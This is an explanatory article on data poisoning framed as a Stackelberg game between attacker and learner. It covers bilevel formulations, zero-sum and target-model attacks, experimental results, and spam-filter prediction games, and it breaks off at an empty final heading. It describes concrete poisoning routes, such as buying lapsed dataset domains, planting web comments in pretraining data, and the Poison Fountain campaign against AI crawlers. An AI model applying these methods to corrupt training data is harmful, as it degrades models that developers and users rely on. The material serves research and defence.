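# Data poisoning as a Stackelberg game between attacker and learner

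## Poisoned training data and games with a first mover

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The attacker controls some or all of the training examples and wants the trained model to do badly, while the learner trains the model. The attacker does not need to break into the learner's computers. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that changing the training data is enough, because the learner's own training procedure then produces the damaged model. Since the attacker acts before the learner trains, researchers often analyse poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it.

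A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The learner looks for parameters that make the average loss over all the training examples small. In practice, it does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

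The average training loss doesn't record where each example came from. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, outputs w for every input, and is trained with squared error. The best w is the mean of the training examples. With 100 honest examples that average 20, training gives w = 20. If an outsider adds ten examples of 75 each, w becomes 25. The learner has still found the best fit to the data it received.

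Learners rely on outsiders because they want more data than they can check. Hershkovitz considers collection typically the most exposed stage of training. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that interference could be cheap. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have lapsed, so anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six then adopted integrity checks.

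An attacker can plant text on other people's pages, because many websites publish comments from strangers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets. In their simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of one recent open training set.

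In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but by January 2026 there was an open attempt at one. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to damaging data, mostly code with errors, where AI companies' crawlers will pick them up. It was unclear at the time whether the companies could easily filter out the data.

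### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Poison Fountain is an example of indiscriminate poisoning, the subject here. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, while targeted poisoning aims to cause wrong answers on one or a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack causes wrong answers on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and leaves the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged.

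The oldest kind of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Two years later, attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to throw legitimate mail away. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) test a similar attack on language models. They mix random bytes or sudden switches to French into the pretraining text, then score the models on clean text. This damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so the learner will usually notice it, as NIST observes, but only after paying for the training run.

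Attackers differ in what they can do to the data. Some can only inject new examples. If the learner has N clean examples, such an attacker adds εN poisoned ones, where ε is the poison budget. Because ε is measured relative to the clean data, the poisoned share of the final training set is ε/(1 + ε), so a budget of ε = 1 means that half the data are poisoned. The ten bad examples above correspond to ε = 0.1 and make up one eleventh of the data.

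Other attackers can perturb examples that already exist. The constraint usually limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so the attacker may alter every image in the training set as long as no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard injection as more realistic, because an attacker must compromise a learner's database before altering the data in it. They allow for one natural exception, in which the owner of some data perturbs them before publication so that nobody else can train a useful model on them. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) works through an intermediate case, in which the attacker keeps real data points but shifts the values that a regression model has to predict, within a total budget for all the shifts together.

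An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its power. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, a perfect-knowledge attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker lacks the test data. A training-data-only attacker has just the training examples, so it must use crude methods such as label flipping, or supplying examples with the wrong labels. Lu and colleagues found these methods weak against deep networks. They studied the training-only attacker, reasoning that learners often keep their test data private.

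NIST classifies the same attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, according to how much the attacker knows about the system. It notes that grey-box attackers commonly prepare their poison against a substitute model and rely on it also working against the real one. The attacker is using the substitute to guess how the learner will respond, which the first mover in a Stackelberg game has to do.

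### Leaders and followers

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published his model of two firms that sell the same good in 1934. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, derives it alongside Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, in which neither firm moves first.

The firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price falls as total output rises, so each unit sold earns a margin of 12 − q₁ − q₂. The second firm's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₂. For a given q₁, this profit is largest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2, which is called the second firm's best response to q₁. The first firm's best response to q₂ is likewise (12 − q₂)/2.

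In Cournot's version, the firms choose their outputs without seeing each other's choice. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone, is for each firm to produce 4 and earn a profit of 16.

In Stackelberg's version, the first firm is the leader. It commits to an output, and the second firm, the follower, sees that output and responds. The leader can therefore put the follower's formula into its own profit, which becomes (12 − q₁)q₁/2 and is largest at q₁ = 6. The follower then produces 3, so the leader now earns 18 and the follower 9. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best respond to it, and that response.

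The pair (6, 3) is not a Nash equilibrium. If the follower's output were fixed at 3, the leader would do better to produce 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. Producing 6 is worthwhile because the follower sees that choice and cuts its own output in response, which works only if the leader cannot go back on the choice. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026) attribute the difference between the two kinds of game to this asymmetry of information in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, a paper about hijacked drones.

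The general game replaces the two outputs with any two decisions. Call the leader's decision x and the follower's w. The follower has a loss f and minimises it, taking x as given:

w*(x) ∈ argmin_w f(x, w)

The leader has a function ℓ of its own and chooses x to make it as large as possible, allowing for the response:

x* ∈ argmax_x ℓ(x, w*(x))

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. It is hard because x enters ℓ both directly and through w*(x), and, unlike in the example of the two firms, there is seldom a formula for w*(x).

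Salas mentions several ways to read such a program. It can be read as a real sequence of moves by two players, or as the leader's problem alone, with the follower reduced to a model inside the leader's calculation. The second reading fits much of the work on poisoning rather well, because the attacker works out the poison against a simulated learner and then releases it, while the actual learner may not know there is a game.

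### When the follower has several best responses

The symbol ∈ in the follower's line allows for several values of w that minimise f equally well. The follower then has no reason to prefer one over another, but the choice may matter a great deal to the leader. Without a rule for which one the follower picks, the leader's problem has no definite answer.

When the follower has several best responses, the optimistic convention assumes it picks the one that suits the leader best, and the pessimistic convention assumes it picks the one that suits the leader worst. Both conventions are standard. The names describe the leader's outlook, so in poisoning, where the attacker leads, the optimistic assumption is the bad one for the learner.

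An example from Salas shows that a tie between the follower's options can determine whether the leader has a best move. The leader picks a number x and wants |x| + y to be small. The follower picks y between 0 and 1 and minimises −xy. The follower chooses y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive, and is indifferent when x = 0. An optimistic leader plays x = 0, expects y = 0, and gets a total of 0. A pessimistic leader expects y = 1 at that point, so would rather play a slightly negative x. But −0.01 is better than −0.1, −0.001 is better still, and so on, so the pessimistic leader has no best move.

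Optimisation researchers tend to prefer the optimistic form because it is simpler to handle, while game theorists more often use the pessimistic one, according to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025). *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that the optimistic form is easier because it can be reduced to a single level under suitable convexity conditions, whereas the pessimistic form in effect gains a third level, a search for whichever of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader.

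This matters in poisoning because a large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well, and some of them do better than others on clean data. Ties cannot arise in the one-parameter model above, where the mean is the only best response to any dataset. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) studies the attacker that perturbs existing examples and uses the pessimistic assumption. It measures the attack by the damage to the least damaged model among those whose training loss is within a margin η of the minimum.

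A useful side effect of the margin is that the pessimistic leader in Salas's example now has a best move. With a follower margin of 0.01, that move is x = −0.1, and its worst-case cost is 0.2. Any x closer to zero constrains the follower's choice too loosely, and any x further from zero directly increases the leader's cost.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, require only that w* be one of the minimisers, without specifying which. In a real training run, that depends on the random starting point and the path of gradient descent, neither of which is chosen to help or hurt the attacker. If the run does reach a minimum, the damage should fall between the pessimistic and optimistic figures.

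### The training run as the follower's move

Applied to poisoning, the leader is the attacker and x is the poisoned data: the injected examples, or the perturbations of existing ones. The follower is the learner and w is the model's parameters. The function f is the loss on the training set as the learner receives it, poison included, and ℓ is typically the loss on clean data that the attacker has set aside. (Lu and colleagues remark that one can also reverse the order and let the learner commit first.)

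On this account, the follower's move is an ordinary training run. The learner does not need to reason about the attacker or even suspect that one exists, because minimising the loss on the data it receives is already a best response. Training a neural network usually only approximates this response, since gradient descent rarely reaches an exact minimum, which is one reason for the margin that Liu and colleagues allow.

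In the one-parameter model, the attacker picks the common value x of the ten injected examples, and the learner's best response is w*(x) = (2000 + 10x)/110. Suppose the learner accepts only values between 0 and 75. At x = 0 the trained parameter drops from 20 to about 18.2, and at x = 75 it rises to 25. The average squared error on the honest examples increases by the square of the shift, which is about 3.3 at x = 0 and 25 at x = 75. So the attacker commits to x = 75, the learner responds with w = 25, and that pair is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

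## What the attacker maximises and what the learner minimises

In the one-parameter example, the learner minimised the squared error on all 110 examples, while the attacker cared only about the error on the 100 honest ones. Lu and colleagues set up the general game in the same way. Write D_tr for the clean training set, D_p for the poison, D_v for the attacker's clean validation set, and L(D, w) for the average loss on data D of a model with parameters w. The attacker solves

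max_{D_p} L(D_v, w*), subject to w* ∈ argmin_w L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

where D_p holds εN examples, ℓ is L(D_v, w) and f is L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w). Both players usually measure loss by the same formula, such as cross-entropy, so the two functions differ only in the data that go into them.

The attacker uses a validation set in place of the learner's private test data. This works if poisoning that harms the model's performance on the validation set also harms it on the test data. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* checks this for regression. In its experiments, the attacker optimises against a validation set, and the poisoned model also does badly on separate test data.

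A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players' aims in poisoning fit this definition, since the learner wants a low test error and the attacker wants a high one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning as zero-sum for this reason. But the learner can't compute its test error, so it minimises its loss on a training set that includes the poison. If a poisoned example moves further from anything the model can fit, and the parameters stay the same, the learner's training loss f rises but the attacker's objective ℓ doesn't change. Lu and colleagues therefore call their game non-zero-sum.

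Attackers usually face a constraint on D_p as well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper about stopping competitors from training on a reasoning model's output, starts from the same poisoning game and adds a detector that the attacker expects the learner to use. The attacker then considers only poison that passes the detector, since the learner can leave out any injected examples it recognises.

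### Earlier games with the attacker in front

The attacker-led game dates back to at least June 2008, when Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton submitted a version of *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010) to a journal. Lu and colleagues trace it to 2009. In the 2010 paper, the attacker controls the "bad" items in the data, such as spam, and disguises them. The learner sees the disguised items and then fits a classifier.

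The learner minimises a loss that counts every mistake, including legitimate mail that it blocks. The attacker maximises profit, which it earns only from bad items that get through, and a heavier disguise lowers the profit on each one. For example, a spammer could send a genuine call for papers, which would pass almost any filter but sell nothing. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat the zero-sum game as a special case and warn that its worst-case reasoning can be too pessimistic. Unlike the attacker in Lu and colleagues' game, theirs wants its own items accepted and has no interest in the classifier's other mistakes.

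In *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, Liu and Chawla (2009) let the attacker shift the whole training set. The learner responds with a linear discriminant function, which separates two classes by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They solved the game with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate moves, scores them, and makes new ones by varying and combining the best. The algorithm needs no derivatives, but it does need the learner's response to every candidate. Computing those responses is quick for a linear classifier and very slow if each one means training a neural network.

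A year later, Liu and Chawla (2010) simplified the payoffs in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* by using a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Adding a constant to a payoff changes nobody's best choice, so this is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The learner was either a support vector machine (a linear classifier that keeps the widest possible gap between the classes) or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Liu and Chawla described the game as a Stackelberg game but solved for a Nash equilibrium. The two kinds of equilibrium gave different outputs for the two firms, but in a zero-sum game they give the players the same payoffs under suitable convexity conditions. The aim was defensive, and classifiers trained at the equilibrium held up better when someone manipulated the data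 afterwards.

### Giving both players the same loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, carried this simplification over to injected poison, in two steps. If the training set is large and the model isn't overfitted, the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data. And since a loss is never negative, adding the poison's loss to the total can only increase it:

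L(D_v, w) ≈ L(D_tr, w) ≤ (1 + ε) L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

The factor 1 + ε is there because the average on the right is over more examples. The attacker now maximises the right-hand side instead of the left, and its problem becomes

max_{D_p} min_w L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

This zero-sum reduction makes the problem much easier because the attacker's objective contains the poison directly. If the loss is convex in w, one can swap the maximum and the minimum, and the worst poison for any fixed model is then the single allowed point with the highest loss. The algorithm finds that point, adds it to the attack, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats.

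The inequality is more useful to a learner than to an attacker. If the largest possible value of the right-hand side is small, no attack can do much harm, and Steinhardt and colleagues used this to certify filters. But a large right-hand side is not evidence that the left-hand side is also large. They point out that the bound is fairly tight only if the model fits the poisoned points well.

A small example shows how loose it can be. A learner fits a single number w by absolute loss, the distance between w and each training point. There are nine honest points at 0 and one poisoned point at 10. For w between 0 and 10, the total training loss is

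9w + (10 − w) = 10 + 8w

which is smallest at w = 0. The total training loss is 10, all of it from the poison, and the clean loss is 0. If the attacker moves its point to 1,000, the training loss goes up to 1,000 and w still doesn't move. The zero-sum attacker scores highly and does no harm.

Adding enough poisoned points at 10 changes the result. With eight, the training loss is 80 and the clean loss is still 0. With nine, every w between 0 and 10 is a best response, so the damage depends on how the learner breaks the tie. With ten, the best fit is w = 10, and both losses are 90. The bound, which was useless with eight poisoned points, is now exact because the model fits the poisoned points and all the loss comes from the honest ones.

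The reduction sometimes gives the right attack. In the earlier squared-error example, the learner fits a mean, which every example shifts a little. Training loss and clean loss both grow as the poison moves away from 20, so a zero-sum attacker would also choose 75. Only one eleventh of the extra training loss comes from honest examples, but the attacker still ranks its options correctly.

Koh and colleagues identified the same weakness in classifiers when the poison budget is small. If no model fits both the clean data and the poison, the learner minimises its total loss by fitting the clean majority instead of the poison. The poison then has a high loss, which also makes it easy for a filter to find.

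### Choosing the trained model in advance

Koh and colleagues address this by having the attacker first pick target parameters that perform badly on clean test data, then look for poison that would make the learner choose them. The attacker can get such a target, for example, by training a model on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples.

Once the target model is fixed, the attacker no longer has to retrain for every change in the poison. When the loss is convex and smooth, a model minimises it exactly when the gradients of all the training examples, clean and poisoned, add up to zero. The attacker knows the clean gradients at the target, so it needs poison whose gradients cancel them. Koh and colleagues also used the target to repair the zero-sum attack, by allowing only poisoned points with a low loss under the target model. A learner that moves towards the target then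 fits the poison better, which the plain zero-sum attack does not ensure.

The attacker no longer searches over all possible outcomes. It finds good poison for one target or a list of targets, so it may miss a better target. A target may also be impossible to reach. In the absolute-loss example, suppose the target is w = 10. Each of the nine honest points at 0 pulls w down with a force of 1, however far away it is, and the one poisoned point pulls up with a force of at most 1, so it can't balance them. Under squared error the pull grows with distance, so one poisoned point at 100 would move the mean of the ten points to exactly 10.

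The same contrast holds much more widely. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that an attacker who can place data anywhere can make least-squares regression produce any target with any positive amount of poison. Most classifiers, however, do have a minimum poison budget. In logistic regression, even the most extreme example can cancel only a limited amount of the clean gradient. If the inner product of the target w and the average clean gradient at w is positive, no attack algorithm can produce w with ε below about that inner product divided by 0.28.

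With neural networks, the attacker also has to find a target model that performs badly, which is difficult. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues tried label flipping with ε = 1, so that half of the training set had wrong labels, but the accuracy of their two networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points. A model trained that way is hardly worth using as a target. In their 2023 paper, they improved on their earlier results by taking targets from attacks that alter a trained model's parameters directly. Attackers can therefore still use target models, though the damage depends heavily on where the target comes from.

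### Freezing the follower

An attacker can also avoid simulating the training run by treating the learner's parameters as fixed at their clean values. The idea goes back at least to a 2004 spam-filtering game by Dalvi and colleagues. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues observe that the adversary in that game plans against the initial classifier, not the adapted one that the learner will use.

In 2021, Geiping and colleagues published a more recent version for targeted attacks, called gradient matching. The attacker takes a model trained on clean data and finds which small change in its parameters would make it worse. The attacker then designs poison so that an ordinary training step on the poisoned data moves the parameters in that direction.

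This gives the attacker the learner's initial direction but not where it will stop. In the squared-error example, ten points at 75 pull a learner at w = 20 upwards. As w rises, the clean examples pull back harder, and the two forces balance at w = 25, which an attacker that looks only at w = 20 would miss. In a neural network, the direction can also change during training, and a learner that trains from scratch may never pass through the clean parameters.

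### The comparison on handwritten digits

Lu and colleagues (2022) tested these approaches on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They used ε = 3% and three learners: logistic regression, a small three-layer network, and a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. In the main comparison, they generated the poison, trained a new model on the clean and poisoned data together, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the test images.

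| Attacker's problem | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison (%) | 92.35 | 98.04 | 99.13 |
| Drop, non-zero-sum game (points) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Drop, zero-sum game | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Drop, zero-sum game with a target model | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Drop, follower never updated during the attack | 0.05 | 0.02 | not reported |

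The zero-sum attack had no effect on the small network and improved the convolutional one, whose error rate fell from 0.87% to 0.45%. This may be because Lu and colleagues' attacker leaves the labels correct, and correctly labelled digits that are hard to classify can be useful extra training data.

The evidence against the reduction is much weaker for logistic regression than for neural networks. Lu and colleagues also ran Steinhardt and colleagues' original zero-sum attack. They report the same figures for both networks, but a drop of 2.55 points for logistic regression instead of 0.02. So the reduction may work nearly as well as the full game on a convex model, depending on how the attacker solves it. Researchers have continued to use it for logistic regression. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), for example, cites a 2021 attack in minimax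 form.

Adding a target model makes the zero-sum attack as effective as the full game on logistic regression but helps little on the networks. For the last row, the attacker updated its poison but the simulated learner never retrained. This is a test of freezing the follower in general, and Lu and colleagues did not try gradient matching itself.

### When no clean examples remain

The zero-sum reduction fails because the learner can fit the clean examples and ignore the poison. If the attacker perturbs every training example, as with unlearnable examples, the learner has no clean examples to fit. Injection always leaves some clean examples, since the poisoned share ε/(1 + ε) stays below 1 for any finite budget.

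Lu and colleagues tested the zero-sum attack in this setting on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a deep network, ResNet-18. The network's accuracy was 94.95% on clean data and 85.77% when 80% of the training examples were perturbed. It was 16.65% when all of them were perturbed, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. They didn't explicitly limit the size of the perturbations, so we can infer little from these figures about how subtle such an attack could be.

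Even here, the reduction is not guaranteed to produce a damaging attack. Suppose the nine honest points are again at 0, and the attacker can move each of them anywhere between −10 and 10. The highest total training loss it can cause is 80. It can reach 80 by placing five points at 10 and four at −10, which moves the best fit to 10 and raises the clean loss to 90. It can also reach 80 by placing four points at each end and leaving one at 0, but then the best fit stays at 0 and the attack has no effect.

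In practice, whether the attacker raises or lowers the training loss seems to matter less than the absence of clean data. Lu and colleagues ran the same test with a 2021 method by Huang and colleagues that perturbs the examples to minimise the training loss. Accuracy fell to 19.93%, almost as low as with the attack that maximises the loss.

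## Stackelberg prediction games, where the learner commits first

In the games so far, the attacker changes the data first and the learner trains on the result. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) reversed this order in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. In their game, the learner trains a model and discloses it, and then a second player, the data generator, changes the data the model will be applied to. In their running example, the learner is an email provider that trains a spam filter on past mail, and the data generator represents everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Spammers can test messages on the filter and reword them until they get through.

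This manipulation happens after training, so the learner's training examples are clean, and researchers usually call it evasion rather than poisoning. Both problems are bilevel programs, with the players' roles exchanged, so a method for removing the inner problem from one may help with the other. The main difference is how hard the inner problem is. Here the follower adjusts emails, with a penalty for changing them, whereas in a poisoning game the follower has to train a model.

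Brückner and Scheffer knew of the earlier games in which the attacker moves first, but they thought this order was unnatural because the learner would see the attacker's move before choosing a model.

### What each player pays

The filter turns an email x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and gives it the score w·φ(x), which is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters w. A positive score means spam. The learner has n past emails with labels yᵢ, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and must anticipate how their senders would rewrite them to suit the filter. Write xᵢ′ for the rewritten version of xᵢ. The learner's cost is

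Σ aᵢ h(w·φ(xᵢ′), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and the data generator's cost is

Σ bᵢ g(w·φ(xᵢ′), yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ′) − φ(xᵢ)‖²

The functions h and g are the two players' losses on a single email. The cost factors aᵢ and bᵢ are positive, add up to 1 for each player, and let some emails matter more than others. For example, a provider may lose more by blocking a business letter than by delivering an advertisement. The last term in the learner's cost discourages large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting. The last term in the data generator's cost is a penalty for rewriting emails, which grows with the squared distance between the old and new features and is large when ρ is large.

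The rewritten emails are only the learner's forecast, based on its training set. The real future emails arrive after both players have moved.

Let C(w, D′) be the learner's cost when the rewritten sample is D′, and let R(w) be the set of samples that are best responses to w. The learner then chooses

w* ∈ argmin_w max_{D′ ∈ R(w)} C(w, D′)

This is the pessimistic convention again, but now the learner is the player who prepares for the worst.

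### Moving along the weight vector

Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem turns this one into a single-level problem, provided that g is convex and smooth in the score and that senders can produce any combination of features.

Suppose the learner has fixed w. Each email contributes its own terms to the data generator's cost, so the data generator can rewrite the emails one at a time. At the cheapest rewriting of email i, the derivative with respect to its features is zero:

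bᵢ g′(w·φ(xᵢ′), yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(φ(xᵢ′) − φ(xᵢ)) = 0

Here g′ is the rate at which g changes with the score. The first term is a multiple of w, so the second must be one too. Therefore

φ(xᵢ′) = φ(xᵢ) + τᵢw

for some number τᵢ. Every email moves along the weight vector, because a change at right angles to w would cost the sender something without affecting the score. Moving by τᵢw changes the score by τᵢ‖w‖², and substituting this into the derivative gives one equation per email:

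τᵢ = −(n/ρ) bᵢ g′(w·φ(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ)

The learner can now minimise its own cost over w and all the τᵢ together, with these n equations as constraints. The theorem leaves one unknown per email instead of one per feature, and one of the email collections in the experiments has 541,713 features.

The pessimistic convention is also unnecessary here, because a convex loss plus a squared distance has exactly one minimum, which makes the attacker's best response unique in feature space. Several different emails may have the same features, but the filter gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the learner which one arrives.

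In the simplest case, the data generator's loss is the score itself, so g′ = 1. If every cost factor is 1/n, then τ = −1/ρ for every email. With w = (1, 1) and ρ = 4, the sender lowers each feature by 0.25, which lowers the score by 0.5 because ‖w‖² = 2. An email that started with a score of 1 would end at 0.5, and the filter would still block it. An email that started at 0.4 would end at −0.1 and get through.

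The same example shows why it helps the learner to anticipate rewriting. If emails were never rewritten, doubling w would double every score and change no decisions. When the sender can rewrite the email, w = (2, 2) gives it an initial score of 2, but ‖w‖² is now 8, so the sender lowers the score by 2 and the email ends at 0. For weights (t, t), the final score is t − t²/2, which is highest at t = 1. Larger weights make the filter easier to manipulate because any given change to an email moves its score further.

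### Three kinds of sender

Brückner and Scheffer worked out three versions of the game, which differ in the data generator's loss.

In the worst-case version, the data generator's loss is the negative of the learner's, so the game is zero-sum apart from the penalty for rewriting emails. The theorem doesn't apply, because h and −h can't both be convex unless h is linear. The learner instead looks for the most damaging version of each email within a fixed distance of the original, adjusts w, and repeats. If the learner uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), this method becomes a variant of the support vector machine that other researchers had already published in 2007.

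With the hinge loss, the linear version used in the example also reduces to a known method, a support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. When the cost factors are equal, the linear game moves both targets up by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ to allow for the expected drop in scores. With κ = 0.5, as above, spam should start at 1.5 or more and legitimate mail at −0.5 or less.

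A weakness of the linear version is that every sender lowers the score by the same amount, even if their mail was never at risk. The logistic version uses g = log(1 + eˢ), where s is the score. This loss is close to zero for low scores, so a sender whose mail already passes has little reason to change it. With the same w and ρ as before, the email that starts at 1 now ends at about 0.67. One that starts at −3 moves by only about 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the linear version.

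The logistic version behaves this way on real mail too. At ρ = 4, the computed response added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. At ρ = 64, it left legitimate mail practically unchanged and still added 7.1 words to each spam message. The difference follows from the costs, since honest senders and the provider both want legitimate mail to arrive. Brückner and Scheffer did not have to assume separately that honest senders seldom try to get round filters.

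The logistic problem is smooth but not jointly convex in w and the τᵢ, so standard solvers can find a local optimum, which may not be the global one.

### Tests on old email

Brückner and Scheffer used four collections of email, each sorted by date. One came from an email provider (169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010), one from public mailing lists with added spam (128,117), one from their own mailboxes (108,178), and one from a 2007 spam-filtering competition (75,496). They trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, and repeated this for 20 different draws. They tested the filters on the rest of the mail, split into 20 consecutive blocks.

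They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). In each block, they compared every pair of filters and counted a win if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. There were 20 blocks in each of four collections, so each pair could produce up to 80 wins.

| Version of the game | Wins–losses against support vector machine | Against logistic regression | Against Nash model |
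|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 50–8 | 29–0 | 2–57 |
| Linear | 54–6 | 48–6 | 17–33 |
| Logistic | 69–6 | 57–5 | 16–14 |

The Nash model in the last column is a logistic regression filter from a similar game in which both players move at once. All three Stackelberg versions beat the two ordinary filters far more often than they lost to them. The order of moves seems to have mattered much less, since the logistic Stackelberg version beat the Nash model 16 times and lost 14 times, with no significant difference in about 50 blocks. The Nash model also lost less often to the ordinary filters, with 72 wins and no losses against each.

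The players' objectives made a larger difference. The worst-case version performed worst of the three, losing to the logistic version 48 times and beating it 9 times. This supports Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' warning about zero-sum models.

The experiment measures how well each model anticipates the general drift of spam. It doesn't show how spammers would respond to these filters, because the spammers had sent the test mail years earlier, in response to whatever filters were then in use. On the 2007 competition mail, which covers only a few months, there was little drift and most of the filters performed about equally well. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computing time increased.

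### When neither player moves first

A year later, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) published a fuller account of the simultaneous game in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. It has the same cost functions as the Stackelberg game, which they consider the better model if senders can find out about the filter before they write. They consider full disclosure a usually pessimistic assumption, since email providers do not publish their filters. If the provider can keep retraining on incoming email, they would model the contest as a repeated simultaneous game.

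The simultaneous game may have several Nash equilibria, and if the learner plays its part of one while the data generator plays its part of another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The Stackelberg game avoids this problem, but in the simultaneous game the learner needs to know that there is only one equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one exists if both losses are convex and twice differentiable, the penalty terms are strongly convex, and both players choose from bounded, closed, convex sets. They need further conditions to prove uniqueness.

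The most restrictive condition is that the two losses have equal second derivatives with respect to the score. Logistic losses satisfy this, since the learner's loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) and the data generator's loss log(1 + eˢ) have different slopes but the same second derivative.

A second condition links the two penalties. With logistic losses and equal cost factors, it is enough that

λρ ≥ 1

If the sender's penalty for rewriting emails is small, ρ is small and the learner needs a larger λ, which keeps its weights small. At ρ = 4, λ must be at least 0.25. The remaining condition is technical and holds whenever the penalty for rewriting one email does not depend on how the sender rewrites the others.

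These conditions replaced a uniqueness theorem that the other two authors published in 2009, in which Kanzow had found a mistake. The old proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of each have positive real parts, and inferred that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8. The 2011 spam tests used the Nash model from the 2009 paper, so the error affects the uniqueness guarantee for that filter but not its score in the tests.

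The new bound was conservative. Brückner and colleagues ran two algorithms from random starting points on 400 emails at a time. Both reached the same equilibrium whenever λρ was at least 1, and they still agreed when λρ was as low as a quarter of the bound. Below that, some runs failed to converge or converged to different equilibria.

Another experiment measured how much performance the learner loses by preparing for an opponent who may not exist. The learner trained either an ordinary logistic regression filter or the Nash version, and the data generator either left its mail alone or rewrote it according to the equilibrium. On the provider's mail, the ordinary filter had an F-measure of 0.957 without rewriting and 0.912 with it, while the Nash filter had 0.924 and 0.925. The Nash filter was therefore 3.3 points worse without rewriting and 1.3 points better with it, so on these figures it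 is worth using only if rewriting is more than about 70% likely. On the mailing-list mail, it was 0.3 points worse without rewriting and 1.8 points better with it, so a probability of about 15% would be enough.

All these games assume that the learner knows the data generator's costs. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ by tuning their filters on mail newer than the training mail. Changing ρ barely affected performance on that mail, but it did affect performance on later mail. They concluded that ρ is hard to estimate without labelled future mail or separate knowledge of the senders. A poisoning attacker has a similar problem when it must guess how a learner trains.

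### Least squares and an exact solution

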